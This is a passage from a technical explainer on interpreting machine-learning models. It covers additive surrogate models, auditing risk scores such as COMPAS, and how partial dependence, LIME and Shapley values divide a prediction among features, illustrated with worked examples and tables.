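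The ranking scores are even weaker evidence of faithfulness. On the pneumonia data, the network and its surrogate ranked patients by risk equally well, but two models can do that on average and still disagree about many individual patients. To find out whether the surrogate explained the network, a hospital would have to compare their outputs patient by patient.

### The temperature test

Tan and colleagues also added an artificial effect to the Bikeshare data to see which of the surrogate's curves would show it. They doubled the recorded rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18, retrained the network and fitted a new surrogate. The data also include a "feeling" temperature, which has a correlation of 0.988 with temperature. The surrogate's curves for both features showed a bump, although the change depended only on temperature. For comparison, they raised the rentals by a fixed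 amount within a range of humidity, a feature with no close substitute in the data.

The extra bump could have come from the network or from the surrogate. The retrained network may have used both temperatures, since either one would have predicted the planted effect almost equally well, in which case the surrogate was right to show two bumps. Or the network may have used only one, and concurvity let the surrogate split the effect between them. The surrogate's fidelity on recorded cases would be nearly the same either way. An analyst could find out which temperatures the network uses by changing one in its inputs while holding the other fixed, and checking whether the output changes. Such days don't occur, but the network will still produce an output for them.

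### Whether people can read a surrogate

Surrogates with pairwise terms and deep trees can be more accurate than purely additive surrogates, but they are harder to read. Tan and colleagues tested this on 50 people, who were either doctoral students in technical subjects or graduates who had taken a machine-learning course. Each person saw one explanation of the Bikeshare network and answered questions about it. The larger versions of the additive surrogate and the tree used the same five features, and the smaller versions used only the hour and the temperature.

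| Task | Additive, 5 features | Tree, 4 levels | Additive, 2 features | Tree, 2 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the top two features in order | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% |
| Mentioned higher demand in the rush hour | 42% | 0% | 29% | 0% |
| Worked out how a change in a feature changes the prediction | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% | – | – |
| Average time in minutes | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 |

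The additive curves were better for seeing patterns. A third of the people with five curves spotted the error in the data, a season label that gave winter high demand and spring low demand. But only one in seven of those with two curves could work out how much the prediction would change when the temperature rose from 15 to 20, while everybody with the small tree could. A linear surrogate with two features was also easy to calculate with, but it hid the rush hour, so all its readers described demand as simply increasing through the day.

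Only 24 people saw the two larger explanations, so the gap between 75% and 58% comes to about two people. The study also tested whether people understood the surrogate, not the network, so a participant could answer every question correctly and still be wrong about the network. Tan and colleagues took the correct order of the features from the explanations. The question about temperature specified that the hour was 11, which makes no difference in an additive surrogate but could matter in the network.

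### Auditing a score without access to it

An outside auditor usually cannot query the teacher and has only a table of people with the scores they received. Tan and colleagues designed *Distill-and-Compare* for this situation. The auditor trains one GAM, the mimic, to predict the risk score and another, on the same features, to predict the real outcome, such as rearrest. Because both models are additive, the auditor can subtract their curves for each feature to see where the score assigns more risk than the outcomes justify. If the score is not linearly related to the log-odds of the outcome, the auditor transforms it first.

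The method worked on two scores whose inputs were known. One was a published formula for the chance that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 recorded features, the mimic recovered the 3, 1 and 1, and gave zero points to the other features. The other score was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and said the score used eight. The mimic's curves for the other eight, which include race and sex, were flat, even though some of them were predictive in the outcome model.

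For COMPAS, the mimic and the outcome model agreed closely on the effect of prior offences. But judged against actual rearrests, the mimic overestimated the risk for African American defendants and for women, and underestimated it for white defendants and for men. Tan and colleagues add that the rearrests may themselves reflect discrimination.

How credible those curves are depends partly on how closely the mimic matched the risk score. These errors measure fidelity, unlike the scores for the five datasets above, because they compare each mimic with the risk score.

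| Score and its scale | Linear mimic | GAM | GAM with pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 1 to 10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club, 2 to 36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police, 0 to 500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| New York weapon formula, 0 to 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Comparing the columns helps to show what a mimic is missing. For the lender's score, curves fit much better than straight lines, and interactions added little. For the Chicago score, the random forest beat every additive mimic, so interactions probably mattered. For COMPAS, all four kinds of model were off by about 2 points on a ten-point scale, so curves, pairwise interactions and unrestricted interactions among the recorded features hardly helped.

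The likely reason is that COMPAS uses information that the table lacks. Tan and colleagues devised a test for this. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the mimic and the outcome model should tend to make errors on the same people. The correlation between their errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. Too little data is a less likely explanation, because adding 3,000 defendants reduced the mimic's error only from 2.0 to 1.98.

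### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica had earlier published the best-known audit of COMPAS, which is sold by Northpointe. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, based on a logistic regression that adjusted for age, gender, criminal history and later offences.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, object that ProPublica assumed a particular form for the effect of age, and that COMPAS seems to have a different one. An invented example shows how assuming the wrong form can produce a false effect of race. Suppose a score depends only on age and is 5 at age 20, 2 at 40 and 1 at 60. There are ten defendants of each age, and eight of the 20-year-olds, four of the 40-year-olds and four of the 60-year-olds belong to some group. A linear regression on age and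 group membership gives membership a coefficient of +0.2. The straight line for age underestimates the scores of the 20-year-olds, among whom the group is overrepresented, so the group term makes up part of the difference. A GAM can fit a curve for age instead, and would give membership a coefficient of zero.

Rudin and colleagues tried to isolate the age term that COMPAS actually uses. They assumed that COMPAS adds up a term for age, a term for age at first arrest and several terms for factors such as a history of violence, and that a person with no criminal history gets the lowest possible total for their age. On a plot of scores against age, the lower edge of the points should then trace the age term. The company's guide for practitioners gives a formula that multiplies age by a weight, so the edge should have been straight, but it was curved. In the article's 2018 preprint, the general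 score falls by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50 and by 0.021 a year after that.

The company responded that the guide's formula was "clearly informal" and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues take this as a sign that COMPAS may transform age, as they had conjectured.

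They subtracted the age term from the score, then predicted the remainder with and without race as an input. In the preprint, adding race reduced the error of boosted trees from 0.520 to 0.506, and other kinds of model improved just as little. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are taken into account. However, none of their models could explain much of the remainder, with or without race, which left a good deal of COMPAS unexplained.

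Their objection to *Distill-and-Compare* is different. They think its GAM probably had the right form, but that no form could make up for the missing features. If age is correlated with a questionnaire answer that the auditor doesn't have, the surrogate's curve for age absorbs the effect of that answer. For example, in the six cases used earlier to illustrate backfitting, the outcome is 2a + b, and an auditor who had only b would give it a slope of 1.67 instead of 1.

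This could easily happen with COMPAS. Many of the questionnaire's 137 items are inputs to the risk score, although most are not, as equivant (the company's new name) explains in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse.

The two reconstructions seem to contradict each other about the youngest defendants. The mimic in *Distill-and-Compare* gave low risk to 18- and 19-year-olds, whereas the age term that Rudin and colleagues inferred is highest at the youngest ages. Only 3% of the defendants were between 18 and 20, so the mimic was fitted to little data on them. Rudin and colleagues' result depends on the assumption that the lowest scores reveal the age term, and they acknowledge that only the company could check their hypotheses.

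Separating the claims resolves some of the disagreement over race. Tan and colleagues deliberately include race in the mimic even if the score doesn't use it, because bias can enter through correlated features. A race term in such a mimic is evidence that black defendants tended to get higher scores than white defendants with similar recorded histories. That could matter to a court even if the program ignored race, as in Rudin's example, where only the surrogate uses race. The term doesn't show which answers produced the difference. For the Chicago score, the flat race term supports a stronger conclusion because the table included every feature the score was known to use.

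### Replacing the teacher

Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model from the start leaves open how to find one. In some tasks, the best way may be to train an opaque model first and distil it. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (November 2026), Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues did this for a 370-megawatt offshore wind farm in Belgium.

The farm sells power in advance and then pays or earns money for deviating from its schedule, depending on whether the deviation helps to balance the grid. A policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in a simulator) decides how far to deviate. Its five inputs include the latest price estimate and a forecast of the grid's imbalance. Operators rarely deploy such policies because they can't see how the policies work. Bruninx and colleagues therefore trained EBMs on the policy's actions, intending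 an EBM to run the farm in the policy's place.

| Controller | R² against the original policy | Cost in euros | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.22 | – |
| Simple price rule | – | 1.47 | 54% |
| Decision tree, 3 levels | 0.45 | 0.75 | 77% |
| EBM with all curves and pairs | 0.61 | 0.36 | 89% |
| EBM with terms chosen by experts | 0.57 | 0.63 | 80% |
| The same, weighted by value | 0.57 | 0.58 | 82% |
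| Original policy | 1 | 0.21 | 93% |

The costs are per megawatt of capacity for each 15-minute period, in a simulation based on six months of real data. The full EBM failed to explain 39% of the variance in the policy's actions, but its saving was only 4 points lower than the policy's. Many of the actions it failed to copy must have made little difference to the cost.

The full EBM already had all ten possible pairs, so ordinary pair interactions can't explain the missing 39%, apart from fitting error. LightGBM, a boosted-tree model that can combine any number of features, reached an R² of 0.72. Interactions among three or more features may therefore account for about 11 points. The other 28 points have another cause, possibly chance, because this kind of policy assigns probabilities to a range of actions, and no student could predict a random draw from them.

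The experts then deliberately made the EBM less faithful. In the full version, one curve raised the farm's output whenever the farm had already produced more than scheduled in the current period. This makes sense if the farm is continuing a strategy, but if the surplus came from a bad wind forecast, the curve would prolong the error regardless of what the grid needed. The experts replaced it with a pair term that accounts for the forecast error, and they cut the model from 15 terms to 7. The smaller model was easier to justify to the grid operator, but its costs were 75% higher than the full EBM's.

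Weighting the training cases by the money at stake brought costs back down by 8%, while R² stayed at 0.57. Standard fidelity gives the same mistake equal weight in a cheap quarter-hour and an expensive one.

Sometimes the EBM's curves also led to a discovery about the teacher policy. The curve for price showed the farm cutting its output sharply between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour, more than at prices on either side. Bruninx and colleagues had expected the response to grow steadily as prices fell. They checked the original policy and found the same dip, then found in the market data that a price in that range was more likely to end up negative at settlement. The curve described only the EBM, so extending the finding to the policy and the market required separate checks.

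## How partial dependence, LIME and Shapley values divide a prediction

An additive surrogate replaces the whole model, whereas partial dependence, LIME and Shapley values run the original model on altered inputs and turn the outputs into a number for each feature. If the model is not additive, part of its output cannot be attributed to any single feature, and each method has to leave that part out or assign it to individual features.

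The examples below use the function f = 2a + b + 2ab to show how each method treats the product term. They explain the function's output of −3 for the input (−1, +1). Changing b to −1 would raise that output to −1. All four inputs are equally common unless the text says otherwise.

### Partial dependence

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced partial dependence plots to help people read boosted trees, but they work with any model. The method needs the model, a table of cases and a chosen feature. To find the height of the feature's curve at some value, the analyst sets the feature to that value in every case, leaves the other features alone, runs the model and averages the outputs:

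PD(v) = (1/N) Σ f(v, the other features of case i)

Repeating this for other values gives a curve. For f, setting b to +1 everywhere gives 5 in half the cases and −3 in the other half, so the average is 1. Setting b to −1 gives −1 in every case. The curve for b is therefore b, and the same calculation for a gives 2a.

Readers who treat the heights of the curves as shares of a prediction are adding the curves together, which the procedure itself does not do. For (−1, +1), the heights are −2 and +1, which add up to −1, but the model's output is −3. The product term accounts for the remaining −2.

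*Greedy Function Approximation* describes this limit. A partial dependence curve fully describes a feature's effect if that effect is added to, or multiplied by, a function of the other features. Otherwise the curve is a summary, which is useful only if the effect doesn't vary too much from case to case. Friedman (2024) takes a stricter view in *Function Trees*, arguing that a feature's effect has no single shape if the feature interacts with others, so the plotted curve mixes properties of the model with properties of the population used for averaging.

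Averaging over cases can hide an effect completely. If a is +1 in a quarter of cases, the curve for b is flat, as b's main effect was earlier. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) warns about this and recommends plotting individual conditional expectations, with a separate line for each case. For f, a quarter of the lines would rise steeply and the others would fall.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains one prediction at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start by describing the case as a set of pieces that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. LIME then works as follows:

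1. Make many copies of the case with random pieces removed.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more it resembles the original.
4. Select a small number of pieces, and fit a weighted linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from which of those pieces are present.

The output is the linear model's coefficients. The additive form comes from step 4, because a linear model can only add its terms.

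LIME's list of weights can be useful without being exact. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of new posts. For one post, LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset.

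Ribeiro and colleagues also note that if a model is highly non-linear even near the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. The method can also fail because of the choice of pieces. For example, no list of image patches can express that a classifier labels sepia photographs as "retro".

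LIME needs a different procedure for tables, because an income can't be removed the way a word can. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses how the software handles continuous features by default. The software divides each feature's range into four bins with equal numbers of cases, and the pieces are statements such as "income is in the second bin". To make a copy, it picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from that bin. It picks each feature's bin independently, so the copies lose any correlation between the features.

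Garreau and von Luxburg prove that when LIME explains an additive model, such as a GAM, each feature's coefficient depends only on that feature's own term. But LIME loses detail, because all cases in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random variation in the copies. If the model gives two of those cases different outputs, LIME's total can't match both.

The bins can also hide a real effect. For a linear model, LIME's coefficient depends on how the average value in the case's bin compares with the average in the other bins. A case in the middle bin of five can therefore get a coefficient near zero however steep the slope is. The effect reappears with four bins, because none of them is in the middle. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that, for a linear model of ten features, switching from four bins to five took all ten coefficients close to zero.

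### How local LIME is

LIME's similarity weights depend on a setting called the kernel width, ν. In the default version for tables, a copy that differs from the case in k features gets the weight exp(−k/(2ν²)), so a narrow kernel gives most of the weight to the closest copies.

Suppose LIME explains the prediction for the input (−1, +1) by drawing the four possible inputs equally often and fitting a linear model by least squares. The coefficient below is the estimated effect of changing b from −1 to +1.

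| Kernel width | Coefficient of b |
|---|---|
| Very wide | +2 |
| 1.22 (the default for two features) | +1.34 |
| 0.675 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.05 |

The actual effect of b at this input is −2, because b = +1 gives −3 and b = −1 gives −1. A very narrow kernel would recover it. A very wide kernel gives +2, the average of b's effects of +6 and −2 at the two values of a. Both numbers describe f correctly, but a user who sees only a positive or negative bar can't tell whether it shows the effect at this input or the average.

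Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the sign can change in this way, and find an example in a model of wine quality data. They recommend a wide kernel, which keeps the coefficients stable, and consider the default satisfactory. But the default is hardly local. It sets ν² to 0.75 times the number of features, so even a copy that differs from the case in every feature gets a weight of 0.51, compared with 1 for a copy that matches it in every bin.

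At the default width, LIME's constant and coefficients for (−1, +1) add up to about −1.6 instead of −3. This gap is useful because it shows that the linear model has missed something.

### Shapley values

Shapley values never leave such a gap. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way for players to divide what they earn together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to predictions in a method called SHAP. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides the difference between the prediction and the average prediction among them.

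The method needs a value function, v(S), which gives the expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The analyst reveals the case's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. The changes depend on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With d features, this is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

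The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i. The first bracket is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the change from revealing i when the features in S are already known.

For f, the expected output is 0 when neither feature is known, 2a when only a is known, and b when only b is known. At (+1, +1), revealing a first adds 2, then revealing b adds 3. Revealing b first adds 1, then revealing a adds 4. Averaging each feature's contributions over the two orders gives 3 for a and 2 for b, which add up to the output of 5.

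At (−1, +1), revealing *a* first adds −2, and revealing *b* next adds −1. In the other order, *b* adds +1 and *a* then adds −4. Averaged over the two orders, the contributions are −3 for *a* and 0 for *b*.

| a | b | Output | Shapley value of a | Shapley value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In the third row, b gets zero although flipping it changes the output from −3 to −1. This is because b adds 1 in one order and subtracts 1 in the other, and these cancel. In the fourth row, after the flip, b still gets zero, and a's share has moved from −3 to −1. Someone comparing the two lists would attribute the whole change to a, although only b changed.

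This could easily mislead a refused applicant. If the applicant could change b, a Shapley value of zero would seem to mean that changing it wouldn't help.

The zero is calculated correctly. It measures the effect of revealing features to somebody who starts out knowing only the population, which differs from the effect of changing one feature while the rest stay fixed. Even parts of the model that play no role in a prediction can affect the result. *Regional Explanations* (2026) proves this for models that use a different linear formula in each region of the input space.

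We can write f in that form, as 2 + 3b if a is +1 and −2 − b if a is −1. Suppose a programmer changes the first formula to 2 + 5b. The model still uses the second formula for (−1, +1) and still outputs −3, but b's Shapley value for that input rises from 0 to 0.5.

### Why the total always matches

Here are the three methods' results for (−1, +1), where the output is −3. LIME's constant is the linear model's estimate when both features differ from their values in this case, so LIME's coefficients are on a different scale from the other methods' contributions.

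| Method | Constant | a | b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| LIME, default width | 1.72 | −4.66 | +1.34 | −1.6 |
| Shapley values | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the prediction, but they would do so for any model, so this doesn't show that they describe the model best or that the model is additive. For any order of the features, the changes take the prediction from its average to its actual value, so they must sum to the difference. Averaging over orders preserves that sum. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) defines this property, local accuracy, as one that has to hold for all models and all inputs.

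The product ab has no additive part in the balanced population. At (+1, +1), its output is 1 and each feature gets a Shapley value of ½, just as it would in the additive model ½a + ½b. Similarly, the additive model 3a + 2b has Shapley values of 3 and 2 at (+1, +1), the same as f. A second explanation at (−1, +1) distinguishes these two models, because the additive model's values there are −3 and 2, which differ from f's.

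Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating Shapley values, is a version of LIME with different weights. Its additive form comes from a linear model that predicts v(S) from whether each feature is known or unknown. The weights are infinite for the set with no features and the set with all of them, which forces the linear model to match the average prediction exactly for the first and the actual prediction exactly for the second.

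The linear model can still be wrong for other sets of features. At (+1, +1), it implies that knowing a alone would raise the expected output to 3, but the correct value is 2. For b alone, it implies 2 instead of 1. A reader can notice LIME's misfit because it shows up in the total, whereas Kernel SHAP moves the misfit to sets of features that the reader never sees.

### Filling in the missing features

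The value function requires an expected output for a case with only some features known, but most models need a value for every feature. The missing values have to come from somewhere, and there are two common choices:

Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Observational: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Here x_S stands for the known values, X is a random case and X_rest is its values for the other features. The interventional (or marginal) version draws the missing values from the whole population, whatever the known values are. The observational (or conditional) version draws them only from cases that share the known values. Partial dependence uses the interventional version, so the height of its curve is v(S) with one known feature.

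Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two versions agree only if the features are independent. If the features are correlated, knowing one provides information about the others, and the observational version credits the known feature for this information.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example. The model is f = x1, and x2 always equals x1. Both are 0 or 1 equally often. For the input (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above average. In the interventional version, revealing x2 never changes the expected output, so x1 gets the full 0.5 and x2 gets nothing. In the observational version, revealing x2 before x1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because it shows that x1 is also 1. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 0.25, although the model never uses x2.

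This seems to break Shapley's rule that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that the rule applies to the value function, not to the model. Knowing x2 helps predict the output, so x2 contributes in the observational game. The mathematical guarantees of Shapley values apply to the model only as far as the value function represents it.

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, and an analyst can change one input without changing the person it describes. To find out what an input does, the analyst should set it and leave the others as they were. This doesn't require a theory of how age, income and debt affect each other in the world. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the observational version and used the interventional one as an approximation that assumes independent features.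 Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with the interventional version.

### The case against each version

The main objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on combinations of features that may never occur. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for observational Shapley values, argues that a model's output on such combinations has little practical relevance and that the results can mislead when features depend strongly on each other.

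In the running example, suppose a and b are always equal, so only (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) occur. At (+1, +1), the interventional values are 2 for a and 1 for b. Changing the model's output for (+1, −1) from −1 to −101 affects no prediction in the population, but it changes the interventional values at (+1, +1) to −23 for a and 26 for b. The observational values remain at 1.5 each.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. Someone testing the altered model for safety would want to know that it behaves wildly on (+1, −1). But −23 and 26 don't explain why a normal case got its prediction.

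*Function Trees* narrows the objection by noting that sparsely populated regions cause problems for partial dependence only if a feature both interacts with another feature and is correlated with it. The same is true of interventional Shapley values. In a GAM without pair terms, a given feature value contributes the same amount in an impossible case as in an ordinary one, so running the model on impossible cases does no harm.

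The observational version also has practical problems. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the distribution of the missing features given the known ones is usually unknown and has to be estimated. An exact calculation needs this estimate for every set of known features, and 20 features have over a million sets. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds that the results are highly sensitive to sparse data. This is a serious weakness because few cases match a given applicant on many features at once.

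*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both versions have serious problems, since the observational version requires extra modelling and the interventional version relies on unfamiliar inputs. *InstaSHAP* (2025) prefers the observational version because the interventional one gives too much weight to a model's algebraic structure and too little to the statistical structure of the data. But an interventional explanation is meant to describe the algebraic structure, so this criticism applies only if the user wanted to learn about the data.

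Chen and colleagues also show a way to avoid choosing between observational and interventional values. In their gene experiment, the observational values did better because they spread credit over correlated genes, although the sparse model had not spread its weights over them. They then trained a model that did spread its weights this way. The interventional values for that model also spread the credit, and this time the credit described what the model used. A scientist who wants correlated features to share credit can therefore change the model instead of the explanation.

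### The decomposition behind each choice

Each value function also determines a way of writing the model as a sum, provided that it equals the prediction when all the features are known and that v(S) depends only on the values of the features in S. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) prove this in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. Both the interventional and observational versions meet these conditions.

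The terms come from repeated subtraction, as in functional ANOVA for independent features. Each term is the expected output when its features are known, minus the constant and the terms for any smaller group of those features. This gives

f_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L), summing over all subsets L of S

The terms add up to the model's output. Bordt and von Luxburg call this decomposition the Shapley-GAM. They use "GAM" broadly enough to allow interactions among any number of features, which makes every model a GAM.

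For f in the balanced population, the constant is 0 and the terms are 2a, b and 2ab. These match the purified terms because the interventional decomposition is the same as functional ANOVA when features are independent, as *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) explains.

Bordt and von Luxburg then show how the Shapley values follow from the terms:

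φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ (all pair terms that include i) + ⅓ (all three-feature terms that include i) + ... + (1/d) (the term with all d features)

The Shapley value therefore splits each interaction equally among the features in it. In f, each feature gets half of 2ab, so the Shapley value of a is 2a + ab and that of b is b + ab. When a is −1, the Shapley value of b is zero for every value of b, because b's main effect and its half of the interaction cancel.

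This can happen in more ways in larger models. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a feature can get a value of zero while appearing in several interactions with different signs. They also note that individual Shapley values don't show whether a model has only main effects or complex interactions, because different functions can produce the same values.

Conversely, any way of writing a model as a sum defines a value function, where v(S) is the total of the terms that use only features in S. The lender's EBM had two correct lists of terms for the same applicant, with a pair term of −0.4 in one and 0 in the other. Shapley's formula splits the pair term equally, which gives missed payments +1.3 and income −0.7 in the first list, but +1.1 and −0.5 in the second. Both results are Shapley values, but of different value functions, so the formula doesn't remove the need to choose a decomposition.

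The interventional version makes that choice through the population. If a and b are independent and each is +1 in three quarters of cases, the average output of f is 2 instead of 0, and the Shapley values at (−1, +1) are −5.25 for a and +0.25 for b. The model is the same, but b's value has risen from 0 to 0.25, further from the −2 that b contributes when a stays at −1.

### When Shapley values recover a GAM's terms

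In a GAM without interactions, each feature's Shapley value is its centred term, because there are no interactions to divide between features. Bassan and colleagues assumed independent features, but Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the result holds for interventional Shapley values without that assumption. A feature's average contribution involves only that feature, so its relationship to the others doesn't matter. Bordt and von Luxburg also checked a trained GAM, and the Kernel SHAP values lay almost exactly on the plotted shape function.

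The observational version does need independence. Take the additive model 2a + b and the six cases used earlier, in which a and b agree in four and differ in two. When a is +1, b is +1 two thirds of the time, so its average is ⅓. The Shapley values are:

| Input | Interventional, a | Interventional, b | Observational, a | Observational, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 2 | 1 | 1.83 | 1.17 |
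| (+1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

The observational value of a = +1 depends on b, although the model has no interaction. This happens because each feature gets some credit for predicting the other, and the decomposition subtracts that credit in a pair term when both are known. Bordt and von Luxburg derive the same result for the model x1 + x2 with normally distributed features with correlation ρ. The observational decomposition contains the interaction −ρ(x1 + x2), which comes from the correlation in the data.

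An analyst therefore can't conclude that a model has interactions just because observational Shapley values vary between cases with the same feature value. If interventional values vary in this way, the analyst can conclude this, unless the variation comes from estimation error. The Shapley value of b = +1 in f is 2 in one case and 0 in another, which no GAM without interactions could produce.

The Shapley values still depend on the scale of the prediction. If the software explains the lender's predicted probability instead of the log-odds, the values include shares of interactions even when the model has no pair term. On either scale, the values add up to the prediction, but only the log-odds values show the model's terms.

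### Explanations with interaction terms

A list with one number per feature has no separate entry for an interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, one for every group of up to n features. With n = 1, these are the ordinary Shapley values, and with n = 2, they are the pairwise interaction values that some SHAP software provides. When n equals the number of features, they are the full set of terms in the Shapley-GAM.

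n-Shapley values provably recover any model whose interactions involve at most n features, if the value function is interventional, or if it is observational and the features are independent. The recovered terms are those of the chosen value function's decomposition, so they may differ from the tables stored in a particular GA2M. Shapley Taylor and Faith-Shap, two other extensions of the Shapley value, recover the same terms.

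For f, n = 2 is enough:

| Input | a | b | Pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, +1) | −2 | +1 | −2 | −3 |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 | +2 | −1 |

The ordinary Shapley value of b is zero in both rows. In the longer list, flipping b from +1 to −1 lowers b's own contribution by 2 and raises the pair's by 4, so the output rises by 2. The contribution of a stays the same, as it should.

With more features, the lists quickly become too long to read. A model with ten features has 10 ordinary Shapley values, 55 values for n = 2 and 1,023 for n = 10. Bordt and von Luxburg propose drawing one bar per feature, with the shares of its interactions in different colours. The bars show how much of a Shapley value comes from interactions, but not always which features interact.

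Interactions among many features are also hard to estimate, because each term is a sum and difference of many estimated averages. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, which contain only a single interaction among k features. They could estimate a three-feature interaction precisely. They could also detect a seven-feature interaction, but measuring it accurately would have taken an impractically large number of samples. With too few samples, the results also showed spurious interactions among fewer features.

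### Is the equal split reasonable?

The usual defence of the equal split is that it follows from a few principles. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) lists four: the shares add up to the total, players with identical roles get equal shares, players who contribute nothing get nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two games. Shapley proved that only his formula satisfies all four. Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different set, one of which is that a feature's share must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

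For the product 2ab, an equal split is hard to improve on. The term has no effect on the expected output until both features are known, so f provides no basis for giving either feature a larger share. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) mentions weighted and proportional versions, but anyone who uses unequal weights has to justify them with something outside the model.

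The uniqueness proof gives Shapley values only limited support. It takes the value function as given, and the choice of value function can shift credit to a feature the model never uses. It also assumes that each feature should get a single number. If an applicant can change b but not a, the effect of b at the applicant's actual value of a is more useful than a fair share of the interaction, which can be zero even when changing b would change the prediction.

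The equal split is legitimate, though, if it is stated as a convention. Sarpong and Commey argue that every additive attribution method depends on assumptions, and that choosing the correct one of two methods is usually a matter of which assumptions one prefers. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. A user isn't misled by b's zero if they know that it is the sum of a main effect of +1 and half of a pair term of −2. Ordinary SHAP output doesn't include this breakdown, so the user has to request the interaction values or work it out by running the model on altered inputs.

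## Tests on models whose terms are known

For most trained models, nobody knows the right list of contributions, so there is nothing to check an attribution method against. A GAM is an exception because its terms can be read from its tables or curves. A test can use them as an answer key:

1. Choose a model with known terms, such as a formula or a GAM.
2. Let the attribution method run the model on any inputs, without showing it the terms.
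3. Convert the method's contributions and the model's terms to the same definition, for example by centring both.
4. Measure how far apart they are.

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires knowing what the model itself computes. Some benchmarks generate data from a known formula, train a model on the data and compare explanations with the formula. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) point out in *XAI-Units* that the trained model may not have learned the formula, so a faithful explanation would get a bad score. They instead built small neural networks by hand, each with one known behaviour. One network computes a weighted sum, and in another a yes-or-no feature changes the weight of a second feature. They compare their tests to the unit tests that programmers run on separate parts of a program. Using them, they found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements an attribution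 method.

### Formulas, GAMs and additive networks

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested five methods: partial dependence, LIME, Kernel SHAP, the shapr software for observational Shapley values, and MAPLE, which fits a linear model to cases that a random forest treats as similar.

The first test used 2,000 generated formulas with up to 1,024 features, some of which had no effect. The formulas combined operations such as squares, logarithms and products, with interactions between two or three features. SHAP came closest to the true contributions, but every method's errors grew with the number of features and the order of the interactions. LIME produced explanations for only 39% of the formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP, and often failed because it ran a formula on invalid inputs. It seemed to improve as features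 were added only because it had failed on the harder formulas.

Carmichael and Scheirer then trained spline GAMs and additive neural networks on real data, with some terms that used more than one feature. The errors below are cosine distances, which treat each list of contributions as a vector and compare directions. A distance of 0 means the same direction, 1 means a right angle and 2 means opposite directions.

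| Data and model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | shapr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
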